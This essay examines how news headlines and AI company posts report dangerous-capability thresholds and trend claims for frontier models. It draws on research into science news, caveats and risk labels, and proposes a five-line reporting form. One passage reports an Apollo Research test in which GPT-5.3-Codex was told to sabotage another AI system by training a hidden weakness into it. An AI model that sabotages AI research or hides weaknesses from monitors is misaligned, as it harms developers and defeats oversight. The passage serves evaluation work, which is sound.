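5. Reading a company's first as the world's first. Sherwood News' *OpenAI releases its answer to Claude Code* called GPT-5.3-Codex the "first AI model" with a "high capability" risk for cybersecurity. It was the first that *OpenAI* had treated as High. Other companies don't rate their models on OpenAI's scale, so the designation could not show that no rival had a model as capable. TechSpot's *OpenAI welcomes the "AGI era" with GPT-6 Astra* (2026) avoided this mistake with one word, calling Astra "its" first Critical-rated model.

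### Ten headlines compared

Two articles about OpenAI's September 1 announcement show how much a few words can add to a headline. The headline of Fried (2026), *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*, reported only the company's decision, while the headline of Forlini (2026), *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, also gave a reason, "hacking concerns".

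The reason a news story gives for a release can also mislead readers. *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026) had a headline in which OpenAI released the model "anyway" because it had taken years of research. The headline left out OpenAI's reason for thinking the release was safe enough, which was that its safeguards had reduced the risk.

The table sorts ten headlines by what they report. They are an illustration, not a representative sample.

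| Model | Outlet | Headline | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Fortune (Goldman) | "OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities—but raises unprecedented cybersecurity risks" | Progress and danger |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Sherwood News | "… first AI model with 'high capability' risk for cybersecurity" | Threshold and release |
| Mythos Preview | Scientific American | "What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model, and how worried should we be?" | Decision, and a question about danger |
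| Mythos Preview | Reuters, in Insurance Journal | "Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated" | Expected harm |
| Mythos family | Fortune (Nolan) | "Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public" | Decision |
| Astra | The Next Web (Constantin) | "OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk" | Decision, with a threshold as the reason |
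| Astra | Axios (Fried) | "OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools" | Decision |
| Astra | Fortune (Forlini) | "OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features due to hacking concerns" | Decision, with danger as the reason |
| Astra | TechRadar (Fadilpašić) | "OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity, releases it anyway …" | Danger and decision |
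| Astra | TechSpot | "OpenAI welcomes the 'AGI era' … its first Critical-rated cybersecurity model" | Progress and threshold |

Seven of the ten headlines report a decision. Decisions are easy to confirm and make clear news, but they are a poor guide to what a company found. Only two headlines concern progress, and Fortune's pairs it with danger while TechSpot's pairs it with a threshold. None of the ten compares a model with the earlier trend.

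*OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) covered OpenAI's August announcement with a headline that left out the uncertainty, although the article's summary quoted the words "cannot rule out". Lack of space does not explain the omission, because two other outlets kept the uncertainty in headlines of about the same length. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess 'critical' hacking capabilities* (2026) used "may", and Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI Flags Possible Critical Cybersecurity Risk in Upcoming Model, Tightens Controls* (2026) used "possible".

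An article with an accurate headline can also have a misleading photo caption. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, reported the June launch of Claude Fable 5. In the photo caption, Fortune wrote that Anthropic had "initially deemed the model too dangerous to release". But the model Anthropic withheld in April was Mythos Preview. Fable 5 was a different model with built-in restrictions, so its release did not show that Anthropic had changed its mind about Mythos Preview.

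### Whether the danger is marketing

Several sceptics suspected that Anthropic was exaggerating the danger to promote itself. Swire called the announcement "a PR success, if nothing else". Lewis attributed some of the concern to a deliberate campaign for regulatory capture, meaning rules that favour the companies they are supposed to control. Reuters reported that Anthropic's framing and its invitation-only programme had raised both the perceived threat and the company's stature.

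Anthropic had something to gain, and Swire noted that security vendors and corporate security executives also have a rational incentive to stress the worst case, even if they privately expect a much milder outcome. Martin observed that organisations rarely lose money by predicting calamity.

Mowshowitz replied that AI companies usually describe the danger as smaller than they believe it is, with exceptions mainly in recruiting and in the industry's early years. He also argued that a false alarm would be a bad strategy if outsiders could soon expose it, and that Anthropic would have received far more attention if it had been able to release the model.

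The commercial costs support part of this reply. When OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High, it delayed full access for developers who wanted to build the model into their own products, and it restricted the riskiest security work. Anthropic gave up general sales of Mythos Preview. Companies also have a reason not to admit that a model has crossed a threshold, since their frameworks then require more safeguards. In August, Anthropic probably understated how much AI had sped up its research, since its public statement was vaguer than its private estimate.

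But the reply depends on outsiders being able to check the claim. They could check some claims about Mythos Preview. AISI ran its own tests, and Anthropic published cryptographic hashes of its reports on flaws that it had not yet disclosed. A hash is a digital fingerprint that reveals nothing about the report, but once the report is public, anyone can use the hash to confirm that Anthropic had written it by April. Wiblin considered publishing the hashes a sign of confidence, because Anthropic would lose credibility if the flaws turned out to be trivial or imaginary.

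A precautionary label is much harder to prove wrong than a definite claim. If OpenAI treats a model as High and the model later proves weaker, the company wasn't wrong, because it claimed only that it could not be sure. It can therefore get publicity from a dangerous-sounding label with little risk to its reputation. OpenAI's wording about GPT-5.3-Codex became less cautious from the technical document to the launch post and Altman's own post. We would expect this if marketing influenced the wording, but people also drop caveats to be brief, and we can't tell the two explanations apart from one launch.

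The charge of regulatory capture has less support. Lewis gives no evidence of Anthropic's intentions, and the government's response to the attention was not entirely favorable. By early May the White House was considering controls on the release of new models, and the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

A company can profit from a true warning, so even a proven marketing motive would not show that its claim was false. Suspicion of marketing is a good reason to discount claims that rest on the company's word alone, such as its early count of thousands of serious flaws, but not to dismiss the results that AISI obtained independently.

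## What research on science news and public warnings shows

OpenAI left out much of its uncertainty about GPT-5.3-Codex before any journalist wrote about the model. One launch can't show whether this is typical. Research on health news covers hundreds of announcements. Unlike in AI reporting, each press release there has a published paper behind it, so researchers can check both the release and the news coverage against the paper.

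### Where exaggeration starts

Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, compared 462 press releases from 20 leading UK universities, all issued in 2011, with the scientific papers they described and the 668 resulting news stories. They looked for advice that was more direct than the paper's, for claims of cause and effect based only on a correlation, and for conclusions about people drawn from research on animals, cells or simulations.

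| Type of exaggeration | Press releases that contained it | News stories that contained it, if the press release did | News stories that contained it, if the press release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause and effect | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Multiplying these rates by the number of stories in each group gives a rough estimate of where the exaggeration came from. Depending on the type of exaggeration, between 70% and 86% of the exaggerated stories followed a press release that had already exaggerated, and journalists introduced the exaggeration in the rest.

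The researchers graded causal claims by the strength of their wording. On their scale, "Drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates" is near the bottom, "might increase cancer risk" is higher, and "increases cancer risk" is at the top. A press release counted as exaggerated if its claim was higher on the scale than the paper's. A similar scale for threshold claims could run from "cannot rule out" through "may have reached" to "has reached".

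The study was observational, so it doesn't prove that the press releases caused the exaggeration in the news. Some findings may be tempting for anyone to overstate, and a scientist who approved an exaggerated press release may also have exaggerated in interviews. But journalists read press releases and often copy from them, so much of the link is probably causal. The researchers also treated each paper as accurate, so the true rates of exaggeration are higher if some papers exaggerated too.

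In these figures, journalists look fairly careful when they start from a careful text. A University of Michigan study of how news stories present scientific claims similarly found journalists "actually pretty careful", as reported by ZME Science (2022). The type of outlet may matter too. Fiscutean and Rosu counted words expressing scientific uncertainty in news from the start and the declared end of the Covid-19 pandemic. Use of these words rose at the start in both general and science-focused outlets. By the end, it had returned to its earlier level in general outlets but not in science outlets. The counts don't show whether the caution was justified, but they suggest that general outlets express uncertainty mainly when the uncertainty is itself news.

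### Whether caution costs coverage

Sumner and colleagues found little support for the fear that a cautious press release will get no coverage, which might lead a press officer to exaggerate. About 59% of press releases with exaggerated advice led to at least one news story, compared with 52% of the others. The gap was also seven percentage points for the other two types of exaggeration. Gaps of this size could easily be due to chance, so the study found no clear benefit from exaggeration, but the samples were too small to rule out a real advantage of 20 points.

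Only 14% of health press releases included a suitable caveat, according to a count in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016), cited in *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest* (Bott, Bratton and colleagues, 2019). The 2016 paper extended earlier work to scientific journals and found no evidence that caveats reduced coverage, though a Dutch study did find a small reduction. None of this work was experimental, so press officers may have added caveats mostly to stories that were exciting enough to be covered anyway.

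*Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial in which nine UK press offices sent the researchers 312 press releases before publication. For a randomly chosen group of releases, the researchers suggested wording that matched the strength of the evidence, an explicit statement about whether the study could show cause and effect, or both. For the control group, they suggested a trivial change, such as "drink" for "beverage". Press offices could reject any suggestion. The researchers then collected 2,257 news items without knowing which group each item's press release was in.

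The same share of press releases, 55%, made the news whether or not the researchers had suggested matching the wording to the evidence. But the trial provides little evidence about the effect of such wording, because the two groups of press releases hardly differed. Press offices had become more careful on their own, so 82% of the main claims already matched the evidence without a suggestion, compared with 91% with one. News headlines matched the evidence slightly more often in the group with suggestions, at 56% against 52%.

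The larger effects come from comparing press releases by what they finally said, which gives up the benefit of randomisation:

| What the press release contained | News result with it | News result without it |
|---|---|---|
| A headline that matched the evidence | 60% of news headlines matched | 32% |
| Main claims that matched the evidence | 67% of news claims matched | 39% |
| A statement about cause and effect | 20% of stories included one | under 1% |

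Press releases with such a statement also got more coverage, 66% against 52%, perhaps because they described better studies. The last row of the table shows that news stories almost never included a caveat unless the press release did, and even then four out of five left it out. Careful wording in the headline and main claim reached readers much more often than a separate caveat did.

In one experiment, Bott and colleagues had people read short science stories online, some of which ended with a caveat. Readers rated either how confident the researchers seemed or how interesting the story was, from 0 to 100. A general call for more research lowered perceived confidence by 14 points, and a caveat that explained the problem lowered it by 19. Interest changed by less than half a point. In a later experiment, a dull topic lowered interest by about ten points, so the test could detect a loss of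 interest.

The researchers also tested nonsense caveats, which began with words such as "One caveat to the findings" but then gave a fact that did not limit them. Even these lowered perceived confidence by six points, so readers were partly reacting to the announcement of a caveat, regardless of its content. A company that adds the same warning to every launch may therefore make its well-supported claims sound doubtful without showing readers which claims are weak.

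Editors decide what gets published, so Bott and colleagues also asked 29 journalism students in a mock newsroom to choose among press releases. Neither caveats nor cautious headlines had a detectable effect on their choices. When students explained a rejection, they mentioned the caveat or the need for further research 17 times if the press release had a caveat and four times if it did not, so caveats counted against some stories. Topic, audience and novelty mattered far more. The sample was small, and students may not choose as working editors do.

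The best evidence on the other side comes from social media. In *Expressions of uncertainty in online science communication hinder information diffusion*, Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues (2024) used a language model to score the uncertainty in about 2.2 million tweets about research. A tweet one standard deviation more uncertain than its user's average got about 4% fewer retweets. They compared tweets by the same user, so a large following could not explain the difference.

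They followed this with an experiment on 292 people, who trusted uncertain messages less than confident ones and were less willing to share them. The effect on sharing was about a fifth of a standard deviation. But the experiment compared two extremes. In one example, the confident version said that a study "unequivocally demonstrates" a benefit, and the uncertain version said that it "suggests" the product "might potentially" have one. Most good science writing is somewhere between the two. The experiment had no neutral version, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from hedging and how much from overclaiming.

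These results are compatible with those on press coverage, because an editor who has to fill a page and a user deciding whether to press a button are making different choices, and a 4% loss would have been far too small for the press-release studies to detect. Caution probably reduces attention online a little, but that is a weak excuse for dropping it when every technology outlet covers a company's launches anyway.

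Press offices can also change their habits. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) reports fewer overstated causal claims in UK press releases after the 2014 study appeared, though the timing doesn't prove that the study caused the drop.

### Whether a precaution raises alarm

Readers may take a precautionary designation as a sign that the danger is real. The closest research concerns mobile phones. Scientists have not established any harm from phone radiation below the legal limits, but some uncertainty remains, so many governments recommend precautions.

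Wiedemann and Schütz (2005), in *The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception*, gave 246 people in Innsbruck, mostly young, a short text in which an international commission said that existing limits protected the public. Some also read about one of three precautions, such as keeping phone masts away from schools or Switzerland's decision to make its limits ten times stricter. Everyone then rated how threatened they felt, from 1 to 7. Those who had read about a precaution felt more threatened, and the difference was statistically significant for all but one of the precautions, which narrowly missed significance.

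In a second experiment with 84 people, the precaution was a demand by local authorities to involve residents in choosing sites for masts. It lowered trust in public health protection. Perceived threat also rose, but not by enough to be statistically significant in such a small group.

In both experiments, some of the texts included a sentence saying that scientists were unsure whether current protection was sufficient. This sentence did not affect any of the ratings, so readers responded to the precaution but not to the uncertainty that was the reason for it. Wiedemann and Schütz thought one sentence may have been too weak to have an effect. If the result is right, though, people who hear that a company has tightened its safeguards will remember the safeguards better than the words "cannot rule out".

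Later work found the effect again but showed that it was small. Boehmert, Freudenstein and Wiedemann (2020) combined the experiments on precautions in *A systematic review of health risk communication about EMFs from wireless technologies*. Information about precautions raised the perceived risk from phones by 0.16 standard deviations and from masts by 0.17. At that size, the average person who read about a precaution would feel more at risk than about 56% of those who did not, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

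*Does precautionary information about electromagnetic fields trigger nocebo responses?* describes an experiment in which people tended to see more risk after reading any brochure about electromagnetic fields, even one that covered only technical matters. Bringing up a danger may be enough to make people think about it, so the precaution itself may not be the cause of the increase.

The two most recent studies found even less. Eggeling-Böcker, Karabetsos and colleagues (2025), in *Does personal relevance moderate communication effects?*, surveyed 1,448 people in Germany and Greece. Advice on reducing exposure raised only one of their measures of perceived risk, and only in Germany. The same group then published a larger experiment, *RF-EMF Risk Perception and Trust in Radiation Protection Authorities* (Eggeling-Böcker, Karabetsos and colleagues, 2026), with 2,169 people and three texts. All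 the ratings are on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Text | Worry | Perceived danger if you take no precautions | Trust in the authorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic facts | 3.31 | 3.90 | 4.44 |
| Basic facts and advice on precautions | 3.44 | 4.26 | 4.42 |
| The same, with an explanation of what "precaution" means | 3.61 | 4.34 | 4.37 |

The advice did not significantly change worry or trust, but it did make readers think phones were more dangerous for someone who ignores it, which is a reasonable inference. The researchers had expected the explanation to reassure readers, since it described a precaution as a response to an unproven risk, but people who read the longest text worried more than people who read the basic facts. Defining "precautionary" is therefore not a reliable way to prevent alarm.

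All these effects are small compared with people's existing attitudes. On the same worry scale, Greek participants averaged 4.30 and German participants 2.55, a gap almost six times the one between the longest and shortest texts.

The type of precaution may explain why the newer results are weaker. The recent studies gave people tips they could follow themselves, such as using a headset, and these made them feel more able to control their exposure. Wiedemann and Schütz described measures taken or demanded by authorities. A company's decision to treat a model as High is more like those measures, since the public can do nothing about it. I therefore expect the older, larger effect to be the better guide for AI, although none of these studies tested this.

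A rise in perceived risk is also not necessarily a mistake. As an invented example, suppose that one new model in ten has crossed a threshold, and that a company takes precautions with 90% of the models that have crossed it and 30% of those that have not. Among 100 models, it would take precautions with nine that had crossed and 27 that had not, so someone who learns of a precaution should raise their estimate that the model has crossed from 10% to 25%. That justifies some extra concern, but not certainty. The phone studies measured how threatened people felt, not whether they thought the authorities had *found* harm, so they do not directly test whether people mistake a precaution for a finding.

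### Words for probability

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives fixed meanings to terms such as "likely" and "unlikely". "Virtually certain", for example, means a probability above 99%. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), Budescu, Por and colleagues tested how the public reads these terms, using 25 samples from 24 countries and 17 languages.

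According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, only 27% of interpretations among some 10,000 people matched the official meanings of the IPCC's probability terms. Readers underestimated the high probabilities and overestimated the low ones. When they were also given the numbers, the share rose to 40%, so most interpretations were still wrong. Budescu (2016) later advised the IPCC to allow narrower ranges when the evidence supports them, such as "Likely (65%–75%)".

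"Cannot rule out" is vaguer than any of the IPCC's terms because it has no official probability range. A company could use it for a possibility of 3% or of 60%. If readers assume a probability near the middle, as they did with the climate terms, they will overestimate remote possibilities and may underestimate likelier ones. Stating a probability would help only if the company's experts had estimated it. Companies rarely publish such estimates, and inventing one would be worse than leaving the phrase vague.

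### Ranges and trust

Trend claims are easier to put in numbers, but writers often leave out the margin of error, perhaps because they expect readers to trust an uncertain figure less. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this expectation in four online experiments with 4,249 people, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020).

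Participants read a news-style text with a figure in it, such as the number of unemployed people in the UK. Some saw only the figure. Others also saw a range, or a sentence saying that the true number could be somewhat higher or lower. The table gives the average effects across the four experiments, in standard deviations, compared with the figure alone:

| Effect on | Figure with a range | Figure with a sentence about uncertainty |
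|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the figure seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the figure | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the people who produced it | −0.03 | −0.21 |

The range made readers see the uncertainty and lowered their trust only slightly. The sentence lowered trust several times as much, probably because readers learned from it that the figure might be wrong but not by how much. Adding only the word "estimated" had no detectable effect, even on how uncertain the figure seemed. Results were similar for immigration, a divisive subject, and people's attitudes to immigration did not change how they responded to the uncertainty.

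The researchers then repeated the test on the live BBC News website with 1,531 readers of an article about unemployment. Some saw a rate of "3.9%" and others saw "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Readers who saw the range thought the figure less certain but trusted it, the statisticians and the journalist about as much as other readers did. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reported similar results with Covid-19 statistics and 10,519 people. A range may have slightly lowered trust in the number but did not affect trust in the source.

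Averages can hide opposite reactions. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of earlier research, reports that in several American studies, 25% to 49% of people took a range as a sign of honesty or competence, while 8% to 20% took it as a sign of dishonesty or incompetence.

Readers may also notice a range without noticing how wide it is. In one of their online experiments, van der Bles and colleagues halved the range for some readers and doubled it for others, but this did not significantly change how uncertain the figure seemed. That is a problem for the AI indices, whose margins are often wide. "Five months ahead of trend, with a range from four to six" and "five months ahead, with a range from one to nine" may leave readers with the same impression. In the second case, a writer would need to add that the model might be barely ahead.

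These experiments tested sentences, but many people see trend claims in charts. Charts of AI time horizons often have a logarithmic axis, on which equal distances represent equal multiples. A time horizon that doubles every four months then appears as a straight line, and the step from one hour to two looks the same as the step from eight hours to 16. Readers who miss this could mistake exponential growth for a slow, even climb. The axis helps readers check whether a model is on trend, but it makes it hard to see how much longer the model's tasks have become. Printing each time horizon in hours beside its point would show that increase too.

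### One label, two meanings

Other fields have had to manage labels that people read in two ways. The evidence from these cases is historical rather than experimental, so we can see what the responsible bodies changed but can't be sure what effect the changes had.

On June 11, 2009, the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic of H1N1 influenza and raised its alert to phase 6, the top of the scale. The phases measured how widely the virus was spreading between people in different parts of the world, not how deadly it was. Margaret Chan, the WHO's director-general, described the pandemic as moderate in severity when she announced it, but many people took the highest phase to mean the worst kind of disease. When most cases turned out to be mild, critics accused the WHO of exaggerating. A page on the WHO's website had added to the confusion by describing pandemics, until that spring,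 as causing enormous numbers of deaths.

An independent review in 2011 found no misconduct but criticised the WHO for lacking a clear measure of severity. In 2013, the WHO replaced the numbered phases with a simpler set, and it later developed a separate way of assessing severity. The word "pandemic" kept its old meaning and associations. The international health rules have included a "pandemic emergency" only since September 2025, and its definition covers strain on health systems and disruption to society as well as spread.

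The WHO's International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) has kept its label and tried to explain it better. IARC sorts substances by the strength of the evidence that they can cause cancer. In October 2015, it put processed meat in Group 1, the group with the strongest evidence, alongside tobacco and asbestos. Some news outlets concluded in their headlines that bacon was as dangerous as smoking.

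Processed meat and smoking carry very different levels of risk. IARC estimated that eating 50 grams of processed meat a day raises the risk of bowel cancer by about 18%, or roughly one extra case per 100 people if five would otherwise get the disease. Smoking makes lung cancer at least 15 times as likely. IARC published an explanation of this difference alongside the classification, but it was longer than the label and spread less far.

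IARC did not change its groups afterwards. But when it classified the sweetener aspartame as "possibly carcinogenic" in July 2023, it announced the result together with that of a separate expert committee, which had assessed the actual risk and left the recommended daily limit unchanged. By then the label had already leaked to the press. The group, which also includes mobile-phone radiation, is for cases in which a causal link is credible but chance or bias could still account for the evidence (Eggeling-Böcker and colleagues, 2025), so "possibly carcinogenic" is close in meaning to "cannot be ruled out".

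The Torino scale, adopted in 1999, rates the threat from an asteroid from 0 to 10 by combining the chance of a collision with the energy it would release. New asteroids sometimes get a rating above zero because their orbits are still uncertain, and further observations nearly always bring it back to zero. An early rating therefore mainly means that astronomers need more observations, but the public took it as a warning. Astronomers later tried different wording for the labels, which were originally "meriting careful monitoring" for level 1 and "meriting concern" for levels 2 to 4.

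In 2005, astronomers relabeled level 1 of the Torino scale for asteroid hazards "normal" and levels 2 to 4 "meriting attention by astronomers", but kept the numbers. They also made it clearer that new observations would probably lower the rating. In early 2025, an asteroid called 2024 YR4 reached level 3, and its estimated chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 peaked at about 3% before falling almost to zero. This routine revision made headlines around the world despite the new wording, though the old wording might have caused more alarm. The rating also still combines the chance of a collision with the size of the asteroid, so a reader who knows only the level can't tell how much each contributes.

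Of these changes, the WHO's separate assessment of severity and IARC's joint announcement are the most relevant to AI, because each gave the public a second, separate answer. The Torino revision kept a single combined number and improved its description. OpenAI's "High" has the same weakness as the Torino number, because one label covers both findings and precautions.

### How far this carries over to AI

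None of these experiments used news about AI models, so the size of any effect there is unknown. Some findings should carry over better than others.

The link between press releases and news is the safest finding to apply to AI, because it depends much more on how journalists work than on the subject. AI companies have even more influence over the coverage than universities do, because an AI company often runs the tests, writes the system card and publishes the launch post, while a university's press office summarises a paper that outside reviewers have usually checked. Readers can compare the post with the card to find caveats that the company left out of the post, but this won't show them whether the card was right.

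The findings on coverage probably apply even more strongly to the big AI companies. About half of the university press releases got no coverage, so universities had a reason to compete for attention. A new flagship model from OpenAI or Anthropic will be news however carefully the company describes it. A small testing organisation's position is more like a university's.

The research on ranges applies well to trend claims, which estimate a quantity as unemployment figures do, but badly to threshold claims, where the uncertainty is about whether a statement is true and often has no number attached. The work on probability words and precautions is more relevant to threshold claims, but it covers topics less like AI. People have used mobile phones for decades without obvious harm, and climate scientists can base their probabilities on long records. Readers have no such history for a model released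 last week, so they may depend more on the company's wording or on what they already think of the company.

A direct test would be cheap to run. Researchers could show each person one of three headlines about the same model, saying that a company has found a dangerous ability, can't rule one out, or has added safeguards as a precaution. They would then ask what the company had found. With about 390 readers per headline, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 40% and 50% answering correctly. It would need about 1,170 people in total, fewer than took part in the BBC experiment.

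## How to report the two claims separately

A five-line form is enough to keep a trend claim separate from a threshold claim. Two of the lines adapt *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities, developed with advice from 23 experts.

| Line | What to write | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Trend | The measure, the earlier models in the baseline, the months ahead or behind, and the range | The numerical range: experiments on other subjects. The rest: new proposal |
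| 2. Danger, with one entry per field | The threshold's wording, its status and who decided it, and the kind of evidence | The wording and evidence: STREAM. The four statuses: new proposal |
| 3. What is new | What the model can do that the company's earlier models and its rivals' models could not | New proposal |
| 4. Decision | What the company did, and whether this was required, precautionary or voluntary | New proposal, with weak support from experiments on phone radiation |
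| 5. Version and testers | Which version of the model each group tested, and under what conditions | STREAM |

Nobody has tested the form as a whole. STREAM is based on expert opinion about what outsiders need to know, not on experiments with readers. The experiments behind the form's first line used news about subjects such as unemployment.

### What each line is for

The trend line includes the baseline because the same model can be ahead of one baseline and behind another, as Claude Opus 4.7 was. The gap is in months because index points mean nothing outside the index. The uncertainty is a range because a vague warning reduces readers' trust far more than a range does. If the range includes zero, the line reads "on trend".

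The danger line has a separate entry for each field because even one field is hard to reduce to one number. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve commercial models on chemistry and biology. It measured what each model knew, how well it resisted attempts to talk it into helping, and how usable its harmful answers were when it gave in. The correlations between these measures were only 0.33 to 0.56, and models with similar knowledge differed markedly in resistance. A single "dangerous" label covering biology, hacking and AI research would hide even more differences.

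Each entry needs the threshold's wording, because "dangerous" means little until readers know who could do what. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that an impressive skill is not automatically a dangerous capability. It uses "gate" for the point at which a specified person or group could feasibly cause a specified harm. A working group at NTI (2026), a non-profit concerned with nuclear and biological threats, similarly holds that inferring a change in biological risk from a test requires specifying who the attacker is, where they would use the model and how the harm would occur.

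Each claim should include its reference point and the document it comes from. Anthropic compared Claude Mythos Preview's help with weapons with that of the tools available in 2023, while OpenAI's High threshold in biology uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline. In Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, "catastrophic risk" covers the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence. In its legal compliance framework, the term includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths, or a billion dollars in damage. A model could therefore pose a catastrophic risk under the compliance framework but not under the Responsible Scaling Policy.

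Sometimes a company has not set a formal threshold. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) recorded that Anthropic tracked hacking under its policy with "no formal threshold". In such cases, the entry should note that there is no threshold and describe what the model did in tests. Using another company's scale would suggest that the company had made a finding it never made.

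The third line deals mainly with the word "first". For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) calls the model the company's "first general purpose model to have implemented mitigations for High capability in Cybersecurity". The claim is about safeguards, not a proven ability, and "general purpose" does not rule out that an earlier coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, already had them. A journalist would only have to write "OpenAI's first" rather than "the first".

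On the decision line, "required" means that the company had to take the action under its own policy or the law, and "voluntary" means that the company did more than its policy required. A single launch can be partly voluntary and partly precautionary.

SecureBio's published assessment of GPT-5.5 is a good example for the last line. SecureBio had access to two pre-release checkpoints from April 2 to April 9, 2026, with the biological content filters switched off, and compared them with leading closed and downloadable models. Company tests need the same detail. Because expert reviews and uplift trials take longer, Anthropic ran them for Mythos Preview on an earlier snapshot, which lacked the usual safeguards. Based on automated tests of both, Anthropic thought the snapshot was about as capable as the released model.

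### Three completed forms

These entries include results that came out after each launch. On launch day, a writer would have had to put "not yet measured" in several places.

The first form is for Claude Mythos Preview:

| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Trend, general | About 5 months ahead of the line through eight earlier Claude models on Anthropic's own index; range roughly 1.5 to 8.5 months |
| Trend, hacking | About 7 months ahead of the earlier trend on Epoch AI's Cyber-ECI; range 3 to 13 months |
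| Danger, hacking | No company threshold applied. Found and exploited unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers on its own (Anthropic's tests). Took over a simulated network without active defenders in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later checkpoint did so in 6 of 10 (AISI) |
| Danger, known chemical and biological weapons | "Significantly help" people with basic technical training: cannot be ruled out (expert reviews, trials and automated tests) |
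| Danger, novel chemical and biological weapons | "Significantly help" threat actors cause harm far beyond COVID-19: judged not crossed by Anthropic, which read this as help like constant access to a world-leading expert (expert reviews and trials) |
| Danger, automated AI research | Compress two years of progress into one: judged not crossed by Anthropic, with less confidence than for any earlier model (mostly staff judgement) |
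| What is new | Much better than Claude Opus 4.6 at building working attacks. Unclear whether it is much better at finding flaws. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came close on some tests within about a month |
| Decision | Access only for partners doing defensive work: voluntary. Safeguards against weapons misuse: precautionary |
| Version and testers | Anthropic: the final version for most tests, an earlier one for expert reviews and trials. AISI: an early checkpoint, then a stronger one |

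A headline and news summary based on this form could read:

> Anthropic withholds AI model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws
>
> Anthropic has limited Claude Mythos Preview to organisations that defend important software, after the model found and exploited unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers on its own. The company could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, but judged that the model fell short of the company's thresholds for novel weapons and automated AI research. The model's general ability is about five months ahead of the trend in earlier Claude models, though the lead could be anywhere from six weeks to eight months.

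The second form is for GPT-5.3-Codex. Its trend entry uses a trend line that Epoch AI fitted later, partly to models released after GPT-5.3-Codex, so the entry is a check in hindsight.

| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Trend, general | On trend: less than a month behind Epoch AI's line through the industry's record-setting reasoning models, and inside its 90% band |
| Danger, hacking | OpenAI's High level, removing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking: cannot be ruled out (passed all the company's early-warning tests) |
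| Danger, biology | OpenAI's High level, meaningful help for people with basic training: cannot be ruled out (above the median expert on a virology test, below it on a test of published procedures) |
| Danger, AI self-improvement | OpenAI's High level, equivalent to a strong mid-career research engineer: ruled out, according to OpenAI (about level with its predecessor on changes to OpenAI's own code, slightly worse on 20 real research problems) |
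| Danger, sabotage of AI research | No company threshold applied. Scored 0.88 out of 1 in a simple simulation, compared with 0.75 for GPT-5.2 (Apollo Research) |
| What is new | First model that OpenAI treated as High in hacking. Passed 12 of 15 simulated break-ins, compared with 8 for its predecessor. Irregular found it "materially similar" to two earlier models |
| Decision | Released with the safeguards for High: precautionary |
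| Version and testers | OpenAI. Irregular and Apollo Research each tested a near-final version |

A form that listed only the fields with company thresholds would have left out the result on sabotage. Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, told the model to damage another AI system in a sandbox, for example by training a hidden weakness into it. According to OpenAI's system card, the model did better than human experts. The test did not show that the model could hide such sabotage from people monitoring it.

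> OpenAI cannot rule out "High" hacking ability in new coding model, adds safeguards
>
> OpenAI has released GPT-5.3-Codex with extra safeguards because it could not rule out that the model reaches "High", the lower of two danger levels on the company's own hacking scale. The model passed more of OpenAI's simulated break-ins than its predecessor, but the outside tester Irregular found it about as capable as two earlier models. The model's general ability is in line with the industry trend.

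The form for Claude Opus 4.7 shows how little a trend result can fill in. Its danger entries are inferences from Mythos Preview, so anyone publishing the form would need to replace them with Anthropic's findings in the Opus 4.7 system card.

| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Trend, Anthropic's models | On trend: about 1 month ahead of the line through eight earlier Claude models, well within the margin of error |
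| Trend, whole industry | Two to three months behind the line through record-setting models on the public ECI (rough figure) |
| Danger, novel weapons and automated AI research | Probably not crossed: Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview, a stronger model in general, had not crossed either threshold |
| Danger, known weapons and hacking | Left open: what a stronger model can do does not show whether a weaker one can do it too |
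| What is new | No record in general ability; third on the public index at release |
| Decision | Released nine days after the announcement of Mythos Preview |
| Version and testers | Index scores from Anthropic and Epoch AI |

> Claude Opus 4.7 keeps to Anthropic's usual pace of improvement
>
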